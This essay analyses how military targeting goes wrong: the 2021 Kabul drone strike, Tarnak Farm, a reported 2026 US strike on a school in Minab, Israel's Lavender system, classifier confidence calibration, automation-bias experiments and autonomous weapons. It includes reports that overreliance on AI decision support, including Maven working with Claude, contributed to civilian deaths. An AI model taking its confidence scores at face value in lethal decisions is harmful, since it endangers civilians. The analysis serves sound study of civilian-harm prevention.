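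US commanders treated the strike as self-defence on behalf of the troops at Kabul airport, and the standard was "reasonable certainty", not the stricter "near certainty" of Obama's 2013 rules. Because permission depended on hostile intent, when analysts read Ahmadi's behaviour as that of an attacker, they also supplied the grounds for firing. Anyone who accepted the identification therefore had little reason to withhold permission, whereas in a planned strike somebody may still refuse to approve a target that the intelligence staff have misidentified.

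A calculation with invented numbers shows how a series of suspicious observations can mislead. Suppose the intelligence had narrowed the search to 1,000 white Corollas, one of which carried a bomb, and the analysts made three observations about one car, each five times as likely for the bomber as for an ordinary driver. Together, the observations multiply the odds that this car carries the bomb by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, from 1:999 to 125:999, which is a probability of about 11 percent. An analyst who had seen all three might feel much surer than that.

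Even 11 percent is too high if the observations are not independent. An analyst who already suspects a driver is more likely to see explosives in a water container, so the container adds less evidence than it seems to. Said found this kind of confirmation bias, along with poor communication and errors in carrying out the strike, but no violation of the law of war. The bias resembles the "scenario fulfillment" on the Vincennes. The drone's video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, but Said thought a viewer could easily miss the child in real time.

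He proposed three remedies:

- Strike teams should have procedures to counter confirmation bias, such as a "red team" whose job is to question the main interpretation.
- Everyone involved should share what they know about the whole situation while a strike is under way.
- The military should review how teams check for civilians, particularly children, before firing.

A red team might have asked how many other drivers in Kabul had loaded containers into a white Corolla that day. The team would have been most useful early, when the analysts could still have dropped the car and looked for another. Two minutes before the launch, a sceptic would have had to persuade colleagues who had grown suspicious of the car over eight hours and feared another bombing.

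In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice not to punish anyone. The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm included measures against confirmation bias, but Hegseth later cut back the civilian-protection programme that the plan was part of.

### Self-defence at Tarnak Farm

Permission to fire was openly in dispute at Tarnak Farm, a training range near Kandahar, Afghanistan. On the night of 17 April 2002, Canadian soldiers were practising there with live ammunition when two American F-16s passed overhead, returning from a long patrol. One of the pilots, Major Harry Schmidt, saw the flashes and took them for fire aimed at the aircraft. He asked a controller on a radar plane for permission to fire his cannon, and the controller told him to stand by.

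Major William Umbach, who led the pair, said over the radio that they should make sure the people below were "not friendlies". The controller then told the pilots to hold fire and asked for more details. Schmidt answered that he could see men on a road and what looked like artillery firing at the planes, and that he was "rolling in in self-defense". He dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, which killed four Canadians and wounded eight. The controller did not tell the pilots that friendly troops were there until after the bomb had hit.

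Schmidt had asked for permission and had not received it. Declaring self-defence meant he no longer had to wait for the controller's answer, although he knew no more about the men below than when he first asked. The declaration also ended the controller's attempt to establish who was on the ground.

Two boards investigated, an American one with a Canadian co-chair and a Canadian one led by the retired general Maurice Baril. They put most of the blame on the pilots. The American board found that the two men had failed to exercise proper flight discipline and had broken the rules of engagement as a result. The pilots could have flown away from the supposed threat. The boards also criticised the pilots' commanders and the way information reached aircrews, since nobody had told Schmidt and Umbach about the exercise.

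Schmidt maintained that he had feared for Umbach's aircraft, and his lawyers pointed to the missing briefing and to the stimulants that the Air Force gave pilots on long flights. Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson, who decided the disciplinary case in 2004, did not believe him. In his reprimand, Carlson called the declaration "a pretext to strike a target" and wrote that Schmidt had run out of patience while waiting for clearance.

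This kind of misuse is difficult to stop without weakening self-defence. A pilot under real attack might die if she had to wait for a controller to agree that the attack was real. A narrower rule could require a crew to leave before attacking if it can do so safely, at least when a controller has just told it to hold fire. At Tarnak Farm that would have delayed the pilots by a few minutes, but troops pinned down on the ground would rarely be able to leave safely.

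### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that at least 165 civilians died, while Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

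Unlike the other three cases, this one has no published inquiry. An officer from outside Central Command, which runs the war, submitted an investigation in April. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the November elections, and it does not appear to have released them since. The account below comes from news reports, which rely mostly on unnamed officials.

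According to The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, gave Central Command a file that labelled the school building as a military target. The building had once belonged to an adjoining naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but satellite images show that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. The nearby watchtowers were gone, the building had three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error probably caused the strike.

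The Decoder, summarising reporting by the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst who noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a software tool that had no link to the target database. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also given Iran's navy a low priority for years, which may explain why nobody corrected the entry before the war made naval bases important.

Commanders may have known that the data was old, even if they did not know about the school. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) cites sources who told CNN that the databases carried warnings about severely outdated intelligence on possible targets in Iran. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If this is correct, the commanders accepted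 weaker evidence than usual for the same label, "military target".

Reports differ on the role artificial intelligence played. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines intelligence from many sources, to identify high-priority targets in the campaign. In March, officials told The New York Times that AI was unlikely to have caused the error, although investigators had looked into the possibility. The article explained that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people rather than AI.

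By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike on an Iranian school, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. This account comes from Erfan's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's investigation, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline goes further than the finding, in which AI is one cause among several.

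The accounts may be compatible. Someone could have entered the wrong label years before anyone used Maven, and the software could later have let staff process so many targets that nobody looked closely at this one. Semafor notes that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, and that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, it is impossible to tell how much checking the software replaced, or whether anyone would have done that checking without it.

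Staff cuts may also have contributed to the error. Michigan Public reported that the Pentagon had cut staff by 90 percent on the civilian-harm teams that help compile no-strike lists. A larger team might have listed the school, but no published evidence shows that anyone was due to review that part of Minab.

### How an identification expires

The crew at Kunduz attacked a building that nobody had approved as a target. At Minab, the missile seems to have hit the place that commanders had approved. Their approval was still in force, but it relied on an outdated identification of the building.

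An identification can lose reliability even if nobody learns anything new. Suppose that staff were 95 percent sure of a building's military use when they last checked it, and that such buildings have a 2 percent chance each year of passing into civilian use. After *t* years, the probability that the building is still military is

0.95 × 0.98^*t*.

If confidence in an identification starts at 95 percent and is multiplied by 0.98 each year, it falls to about 78 percent after ten years. If the commander requires 90 percent confidence to fire, the identification falls below that threshold after about two years and eight months (0.95 × 0.98^2.7 ≈ 0.9), but its database entry looks the same as before.

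The 2 percent figure is invented, and the true rate would vary widely by type of target. A missile silo is rarely converted to civilian use, an office on the edge of a base might easily change hands, and a mobile launcher's position can be out of date within an hour. Forces could estimate these rates by rechecking a sample of old entries and counting how many had changed.

The calculation supports giving each identification an expiry date that depends on the type of target. An approval would lapse on that date unless someone had checked the target again. On a long list, even a small annual rate of change affects many targets. If a force plans to hit 1,000 buildings that it last checked ten years ago, and 2 percent of them change use each year, about 183 will have changed, even if every original identification was right.

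Commanders in the first days of a war may think they have no time to recheck 1,000 buildings, but software could do some of the work. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour automatically comparing target files with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflicts to a person. Such a comparison might have caught the error in Minab, because there was a fair amount of public information about the school. Commanders would still have had to act on the warning, and according to CNN's sources they had already bypassed other warnings.

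Old data may also have delayed the explanation. In July, Associated Press (2026) quoted an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. By then analysts had completed only two of the three usual stages of damage assessment. CNN's sources said commanders had not ordered the third, a review of all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures going back several years.

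### How often misidentification harmed civilians

Single cases cannot show how common such errors are. In a 2018 report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, Larry Lewis found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. The rest were, broadly, civilians harmed when the forces hit a valid target nearby. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 percent.

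Some of his examples closely resemble the Kabul strike. In one from February 2010, more than a decade before Said's report, the people with the best evidence were already separate from the person giving permission. A drone crew in the Afghan province of Uruzgan watched three vehicles for hours and took them for an approaching enemy force. Imagery analysts elsewhere were more cautious and reported that children were present, but they could reach the ground commander only through the drone crew, who did not pass this on. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

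Lewis also cites a study, limited to one period of the war in Afghanistan, that found the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft. He argues that drones' good cameras and precise weapons encouraged forces to adopt poor targeting procedures.

After 2009, staff planning operations for the international force in Afghanistan spent more time learning what normal civilian life looked like in an area, and commanders placed troops so that they would be less likely to need air strikes. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under fire. Civilian casualties from the force's operations fell, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness or rise in the force's own casualties. Several things changed at once, so it is hard to separate the effect of any single measure.

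Lewis concludes that governments in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons should concentrate on reducing mistaken attacks, and should apply human judgement throughout planning and targeting. The talks had concentrated on keeping a person in control of the final decision to fire. He also proposes comparing the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. If autonomous weapons had the lower rate, he suggests, using them might count as one of the feasible precautions the law requires.

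The cases above support part of this. People made the final decision at Kunduz, Kabul and Tarnak Farm, and much of the information that could have stopped the strikes was available earlier or elsewhere. Comparing error rates fairly would be harder. Lewis recommends using autonomous weapons first in places with few civilians, such as under water. That is sensible, but it would give the weapons a low error rate even if they were worse at telling targets apart than soldiers in a crowded town. A fair test would compare weapons and soldiers on the same kinds of target in the same surroundings.

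Lewis's figures are now dated, and newer ones depend heavily on who counts. In 2021 the reporter Azmat Khan examined more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's own assessments of civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The military had attributed about 4 percent of the cases to misidentification. At the sites Khan's team visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. A military that judged its weapons by outcomes could therefore have missed most of the errors Lewis wanted to count if it used only its own assessments.

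## What an AI system's confidence score tells the person who approves a strike

Targeting software often attaches a confidence score to each target it proposes, such as "launcher, 0.94". An officer will probably read that as a 94 percent chance that the target is a launcher. She may be right, but the way the software calculates the score doesn't guarantee it. To find out, someone has to compare many of the software's proposals with what the targets turned out to be, which will be hard for a force that undercounts its mistakes.

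### How a classifier produces a score

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images, into categories. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass an image's pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. Developers train a network on labelled images, adjusting the numbers in those layers until the right category usually gets the highest result.

The last layer produces one raw number for each category. A formula called softmax turns the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the only categories are launcher and lorry, with raw numbers *a* and *b*, the score for launcher is

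*e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*), where *e* is about 2.718.

Raw numbers of 4 and 1.25 give a launcher score of 0.94. If the developers double every raw number, this score rises to 0.996, but the same category still comes first for every image, so the classifier makes the same mistakes. Two classifiers can therefore be equally accurate and report very different confidence.

Training often makes a network's confidence scores too high. The usual method keeps raising the scores for images the network already classifies correctly, and this can continue after the network's accuracy on new images has stopped improving.

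The scores also have to add up to 1 whatever is in the picture. If the developers trained the classifier only on images of launchers and lorries, it must divide the full score between those two categories even when the image shows a mobile crane. The crane could score 0.94 as a launcher because it looks even less like a lorry. A third category, "other", would help only if the training images included objects resembling cranes.

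### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. In a well-calibrated system, about 94 percent of answers scored 0.94 are correct, as are about 70 percent of those scored 0.70. Testers measure this by running the system on images whose contents they know and grouping the answers by score. The table shows an invented test on 1,000 images.

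| Average score in the group | Number of images | Share of answers that were right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.94 | 500 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

In this example, when the classifier gives a score of 0.94, it is right 82 times in 100. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of images in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.094.

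Engineers can often reduce a classifier's overconfidence by dividing the raw numbers behind its scores by a constant, chosen so that the scores fit the test results. Dividing by 1.8 would lower the launcher's score from 0.94 to 0.82. The classifier would make as many mistakes as before, but its scores would better match how often it is right.

Scores with a low average error can still be wrong under particular conditions, for instance too low by day and too high at night. A well-calibrated system can also be useless. If one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, software that gives every vehicle a score of 0.005 is perfectly calibrated but cannot help anyone find a launcher.

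Checking calibration also takes many cases, because a perfectly calibrated system that gives 100 targets a score of 0.94 might by chance identify only 90 of them correctly, or 98.

### When the target is rare

Even if a detector does well in tests, most of the vehicles it flags may be lorries when missile launchers are rare. Suppose that in tests it finds 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of lorries, and that one vehicle in 200 on the roads is a launcher and the rest are lorries. Among 20,000 vehicles, it will flag 95 of the 100 launchers and 398 of the 19,900 lorries, so a flagged vehicle has only about a 19 percent chance of being a launcher.

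A second sensor can help a great deal or not at all, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes.

| Vehicles left after each check | Launchers | Lorries | Chance that a vehicle is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| One sensor flags it | 95 | 398 | 19% |
| Two sensors flag it, with independent errors | 90 | 8 | 92% |
| Two sensors flag it, but the second flags half of the same lorries | 90 | 199 | 31% |
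| Two sensors flag it, but the second repeats all the first one's errors | 95 | 398 | 19% |

Two sensors' errors about a vehicle are independent if a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Two cameras looking at the same long tarpaulin from the same angle will probably fail together. A camera and a radar are less likely to fail together, although a lorry loaded with steel pipes might fool both.

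An earlier approval that rests on the same flag adds no evidence, like the case in the last row of the table. If an intelligence officer approves a vehicle only because the detector flagged it, the chance that it is a launcher is still 19 percent. The approval from the Vincennes captain's superior likewise added no evidence. The chance rises only if the officer also looked at something else, such as a scout's report, and would have rejected the vehicle if that report had contradicted the flag.

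Scores that were well calibrated in testing can also be far too high where targets are rare. Suppose half the vehicles in the test were launchers and half were lorries. An image that scored 0.94 was then 94/6, or about 15.7, times as likely to come from a launcher as from a lorry. On a road with 199 lorries for every launcher, the odds that an image with the same score shows a launcher are 15.7 to 199, or a chance of about 7 percent.

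### Unfamiliar scenes and decoys

That calculation assumes that launchers and lorries look the same in the war as in the test, but snow, smoke, a new camera or a different camouflage net can make a launcher look unlike any in the training images. The network may also have relied on the wrong clue. If most of the launchers in its training images stood on bare desert and most of the lorries on roads, a lorry that pulled onto the sand could score 0.94. The officer would get no warning, because the network calculates its scores the same way for familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

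Trumbull writes in Articles of War that an autonomous weapon's software may perform differently in new surroundings if it was trained on synthetic data, and may stop behaving as it did in testing if it keeps learning during a mission.

A December 2024 Washington Post investigation describes two Israeli tools that show how narrow a learned clue can be. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said the tool did a week's work in 30 minutes. An enemy who learned what it looked for could switch to another fabric, or spread the old one over a farmer's ditch. The other tool processed Arabic conversations. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit.

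Decoys make a detection less reliable than ordinary look-alikes do, because the enemy chooses how many to build. If the enemy adds 1,000 inflatable launchers to the roads in the example, each as likely as a real one to trigger the detector, the chance that a flagged vehicle is a real launcher falls from 19 to about 7 percent. A second camera, which raised the figure to 92 percent without decoys, now raises it only to 9 percent because the decoys trigger it too. A sensor that detects engine heat might do much better, as long as the enemy hasn't put heaters in the decoys.

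### Three claims that a score may seem to support

Even a well-calibrated score supports only the claim that testers checked. An officer approving a strike usually needs three claims to be true, and each requires different evidence:

- The object is of a certain type, such as a missile launcher or a white Toyota.
- It is the particular object that she is looking for.
- Attacking it is lawful.

In Kabul in 2021, analysts correctly identified the car as a white Corolla, but it was not the Corolla in the intelligence warning. At Minab, the missile seems to have hit the intended building, which had become a school. An excellent image classifier could have correctly identified a "white Corolla" or a "two-storey building" with a high confidence score without preventing either mistake.

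Doubts about the three claims also accumulate. Suppose there is a 94 percent chance that a vehicle is of the right type, an 80 percent chance that a vehicle of that type is the one the officer wants, and a 90 percent chance that the wanted vehicle is still in military use. The chance that all three claims are true is 0.94 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 68 percent. An officer who sees only the 94 percent may think the case for a strike is much stronger than it is.

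For some targets, knowing the type is almost enough to establish the third claim. A tank is a military objective by its nature, as Trumbull notes, whereas a bridge or a phone mast is one only in some circumstances. But even an attack on a tank is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and a confidence score for "tank" doesn't measure whether it would be.

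Software can estimate part of the civilian harm, though sometimes crudely. A soldier told the Washington Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast and dividing by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 percent or less, a building showed green and could go to a commander for a decision. Phones that were switched off and children without phones would make that figure too low. The figure also covered the whole district rather than each building, so if three of four equal-sized buildings were empty and the fourth was full, the district would be 25 percent occupied and all four would show green.

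### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known example of a targeting score comes from Lavender, an Israeli program that reportedly rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relied on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

According to these sources, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by comparing them with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had selected. They judged that 90 percent had been correctly identified, and the army then approved the program's widespread use against suspected junior militants. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. If 10 percent were errors, the list wrongly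 included 3,700 people, though not all of them would have been attacked.

The sample check was better than a laboratory test in one respect. Staff checked people the program had actually marked, so the 90 percent already took account of how rare militants were in the population. A few hundred cases are also enough to estimate such a figure to within a few percentage points. There were other weaknesses:

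- The check measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, and not membership of its military wing. A source who worked with the developers said that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.
- The cut-off moved. A senior officer identified as B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a looser definition brought in police and civil defence workers.
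- Clues that worked before the war may have stopped working. The Washington Post reports that frequent changes of phone number or address could raise a person's score, and almost everyone in Gaza had to leave home during the war.

Because of the second weakness, the 90 percent figure could not apply to everyone the program later marked. Suppose a first list of 10,000 people is 90 percent correct, and lowering the cut-off adds 10,000 more, of whom only 60 percent are militants. The combined list contains 5,000 errors and is 75 percent correct.

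The third problem, a change in people's behavior since the data was collected, can be just as serious. Suppose that before the war, half of militants but only one civilian in 20 changed phones often. The habit then multiplied the odds that someone was a militant by ten. If 80 percent of militants and 60 percent of civilians change phones often during the war, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. A program trained on the prewar data would still multiply them by ten.

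+972 Magazine also reports that people barely checked the results. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mainly listening for a man's voice, because the armed groups had no women. If half of the people listed by mistake had been women, this check would have raised the accuracy from 90 to about 95 percent. But it could not catch the mistake when the person was a civilian man, and B. said that most errors arose when a militant had passed his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

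The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm case by case.

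The Washington Post's account, from more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, contradicts parts of both. Three of them confirmed that Lavender assigned people a likelihood score. A rule required analysts to have two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the military reduced this to one at the start of the war. Vetting took from three minutes to five hours, much longer than 20 seconds. But one soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction, and another person said the only requirement at times was that the target was male.

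Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that nobody can fully test the reported claims unless the military gives access to its systems. The sources' timings are also hard to reconcile, because one told +972 Magazine that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said that approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war.

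If B.'s account is accurate, a score came close to serving as permission. Commanders had given permission in advance to attack any member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, including at home. The score then determined who counted as a member, and the only remaining safeguards were a check for a man's voice and a limit on civilian deaths. Nobody separately judged whether an individual man on the list was a militant. If the IDF's description is right, an analyst made that judgement every time, using the score as only one source.

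The moving cut-off is troubling whatever share of targets it affected. A commander may have good reason to lower a firing threshold when missing an enemy would do more harm, but a shortage of targets doesn't change the harm from missing an enemy or from striking the wrong target.

The Post also found that intelligence reports for senior commanders did not distinguish findings by algorithms from findings by people. A former official doubted that those who wrote the reports always knew which findings came from algorithms. A commander with two reports about the same man might have taken them for independent evidence when both came from the same program.

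### How people respond to a machine's advice

Having a person check a machine's advice helps only if she can recognise when it is wrong. Psychologists use "automation bias" to mean following a machine's wrong advice and "algorithm aversion" to mean rejecting its correct advice. Recent experiments have found many cases of both.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online experiment in which people checked facts with the help of an AI system's predictions. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. They also made less effort when the system's confidence was high. The best policy in this setting was to let the AI decide the high-confidence cases and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. That policy would be dangerous for strikes if the confidence scores were badly calibrated, because nobody would review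 the mistakes the system made with high confidence.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

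The main comparison covered cases in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, in which the AI contradicted their first answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these cases and the public in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected right advice in about 45 percent. The first two percentages understate automation bias because they are shares of all the contradictions, including those where the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

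Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made little difference to the public. The cadets' response is encouraging because thorough testing is a good reason to trust a system. Training may explain their better results, but the experiment cannot prove it because the groups differed in other ways. The public took the survey three years before the cadets and answered only 52 percent of practice rounds correctly, barely better than guessing, compared with 77 percent for the cadets.

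In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, then removed the faces and asked whether each pair was the same person. After a first answer, participants saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3 percent of the time. The advice improved their accuracy, most when they had seen the faces only briefly. But on average their final answers were still less accurate than the system's decisions alone, because they overruled some of its right answers. Their accuracy also fell when the system was wrong.

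People can also follow advice that contains no information. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or for civilians, and had to remember which symbol had been on one of them. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. Participants who changed their minds had been less sure of their first answers.

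Professional experience helps but does not solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. The review reports that when later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while background information about the patient did.

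The results differ partly because Kahn's participants could check the advice against a guide, while Holbrook's had only a fading memory to rely on. Few of Kahn's participants followed the advice when it was wrong, but most of Holbrook's deferred to the AI. An officer who has never seen the raw intelligence behind a recommendation is probably closer to Holbrook's participants, though none of these experiments reproduces her situation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such studies, found that most used novices and that a third simulated the AI.

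People also misidentify targets without any machine, and they alone made some of the worst errors described in the inquiries. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his anger. Decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat. Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the laws of war better than people do. One of +972's sources similarly said of Lavender that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

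Heller is right to compare machines with real soldiers, but the contrast between them is weaker because, as he also points out, an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people wrote. An angry or hurried officer who no longer examines each target may still decide who counts as a militant in the training data, or how low to set the cut-off score, and her mistake then affects everyone on the target list.

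### Procedures proposed for the Australian Army

If people are poor judges of a machine's advice, a fixed procedure might help them. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, published an article proposing five such procedures. It begins with a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. Analysts she has never met spent 16 hours studying the target. Her legal officer has 30 seconds to advise her, and no Australian procedure covers the situation. She improvises some questions, approves the strike, and is still thinking about it six months later.

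| Proposed procedure | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reads out the recommendation, score, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each | A missing source, or a model the unit does not recognise | A badly calibrated score that everyone reads out correctly |
| Staff flag targets when the training data is of unknown origin, the model comes from a partner, or someone has recently updated it | Repeated problems with one model, at a later review | The error in the present strike, which the flag does not stop |
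| A second authority approves strikes above a set level of risk | A misreading by the first commander | Any error in evidence that both of them rely on |
| The legal officer asks five set questions | A target that nobody has verified apart from the AI | Poor verification that sounds adequate in a short answer |
| The unit reviews each AI-recommended strike afterwards | Scores that are regularly too high | Lawful targets that the unit wrongly rejected |

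The most useful item is the legal officer's first question, which is whether the target is lawful based on the verification the unit holds, "independent of the AI". By +972's account of Lavender, the correct answer for most junior suspects would have been no. In the 02:47 example, the answer depends on how the ally's analysts spent the 16 hours of study. Their work is independent evidence if they watched the target themselves, but much less so if they reviewed material the model had selected.

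Reading out the source of a recommendation would also address the problem of Israeli reports that mixed findings by people and algorithms. It would help little with calibration, because a commander who hears "0.94" from a familiar model still doesn't know how often that model is right at that score. A unit could add the model's record to the script, such as how many of the last 200 targets in this area with a score above 0.9 proved correct. The proposed reviews could supply that figure if they recorded what each target turned out to be, including those that commanders rejected.

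Time is the hardest constraint, because five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each question and its answer. The Cove's article reminds commanders that they can refuse, but it does not specify what happens if the time runs out. A written rule that an unanswered question means no strike, except in self-defence, would make refusing easier for a junior officer when an ally is pressing for a quick decision.

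## Autonomous weapons: permission given before the target is found

An officer who uses an autonomous weapon permits attacks on a category of object within a given area and period, before anyone has found a target. When she approves a strike from a list compiled by software, she approves a particular target, even if she has little time to examine it.

Suppose a brigade commander launches a loitering weapon, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target when it finds one. Her order permits it to attack enemy rocket launchers inside a marked square, five kilometres on each side, for 40 minutes. At launch she doesn't know whether the square contains any launchers or where they might be. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description called a target profile. Some minutes later its camera detects a long vehicle under trees, the software classifies it as a launcher,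 and the weapon dives.

Unlike approval for a planned strike, her permission comes before the weapon finds the vehicle under the trees, so she cannot base it on evidence about that vehicle. She has to rely on other evidence, such as how often the weapon misidentifies lorries as launchers, how many lorries use the roads in the square, and how long both figures will stay accurate.

### Finding a fact and making a choice

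Sari distinguishes identification from selection, both of which a weapon does after launch. Identification is a finding of fact, such as "this vehicle is a launcher", and is either right or wrong. Selection, in its narrow sense, is a choice between courses of action, such as attacking the northern launcher before the southern one. The word has this sense in Additional Protocol I, which requires an attacker who can choose between similar objectives to select the one that endangers civilians least.

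Selection is separate from permission. A weapon that finds two launchers in the square identifies each and then selects one, but the commander's order already covered both. A weapon can also make a poor choice between two lawful targets that it has identified correctly.

People do part of each task, even for a fully autonomous weapon. They decide that launchers are worth attacking, build the target profile and write the rule for ranking several launchers. Sari thinks no weapon in the field can yet carry out the whole process from finding a new kind of target to approving an attack on it. Writers most often cite the case of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya in 2020. A UN panel credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari points out that the panel's account does not establish that the drone developed and validated its own targets.

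Sari uses two real weapons as models to show how people and machines might share the four parts of verifying a target.

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, hunts air defence radars. It flies to an area its operators chose, detects radar signals and compares them with a library of enemy signals. When a signal matches, it dives onto the transmitter. The operators don't need to know where the radar is before launch. The SPICE-250, made by the Israeli company Rafael, is a guided bomb with a camera and software that learns what a type of target looks like. Normally an operator assigns each bomb a particular target. According to the manufacturer, the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for mobile air defence systems and self-propelled guns,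 ranks what it finds and attacks.

| Part of verification | Radar hunter modelled on the Harpy | Camera-guided weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff compile the signal library; the weapon listens for signals | Staff supply images of each target type; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Judging reliability | Staff set how close a match must be; the weapon measures the match | The same, but the match depends on visual features that the software has learned |
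| Deciding legal status | People, before launch | People, before launch, for each category |
| Picking out the individual object | The weapon, when a signal matches | The weapon, which may also rank several objects and track one until impact |

The machine's task is harder in the second column, though the two columns look alike. An enemy air defence signal is close to being the reason the radar is a lawful target. A long barrel and a certain outline are only signs that a vehicle may be a self-propelled gun, and something harmless could share them. The camera-guided weapon also has to keep tracking the right vehicle between detecting it and hitting it. If its software kept adjusting the target profile after launch, it would change the description that people had approved.

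Sari concludes that nobody can complete verification when the weapon is activated, because the duty applies to the specific object about to be hit, and the weapon has not yet found one. If no person later establishes that a vehicle under the trees is a launcher, the weapon must do so.

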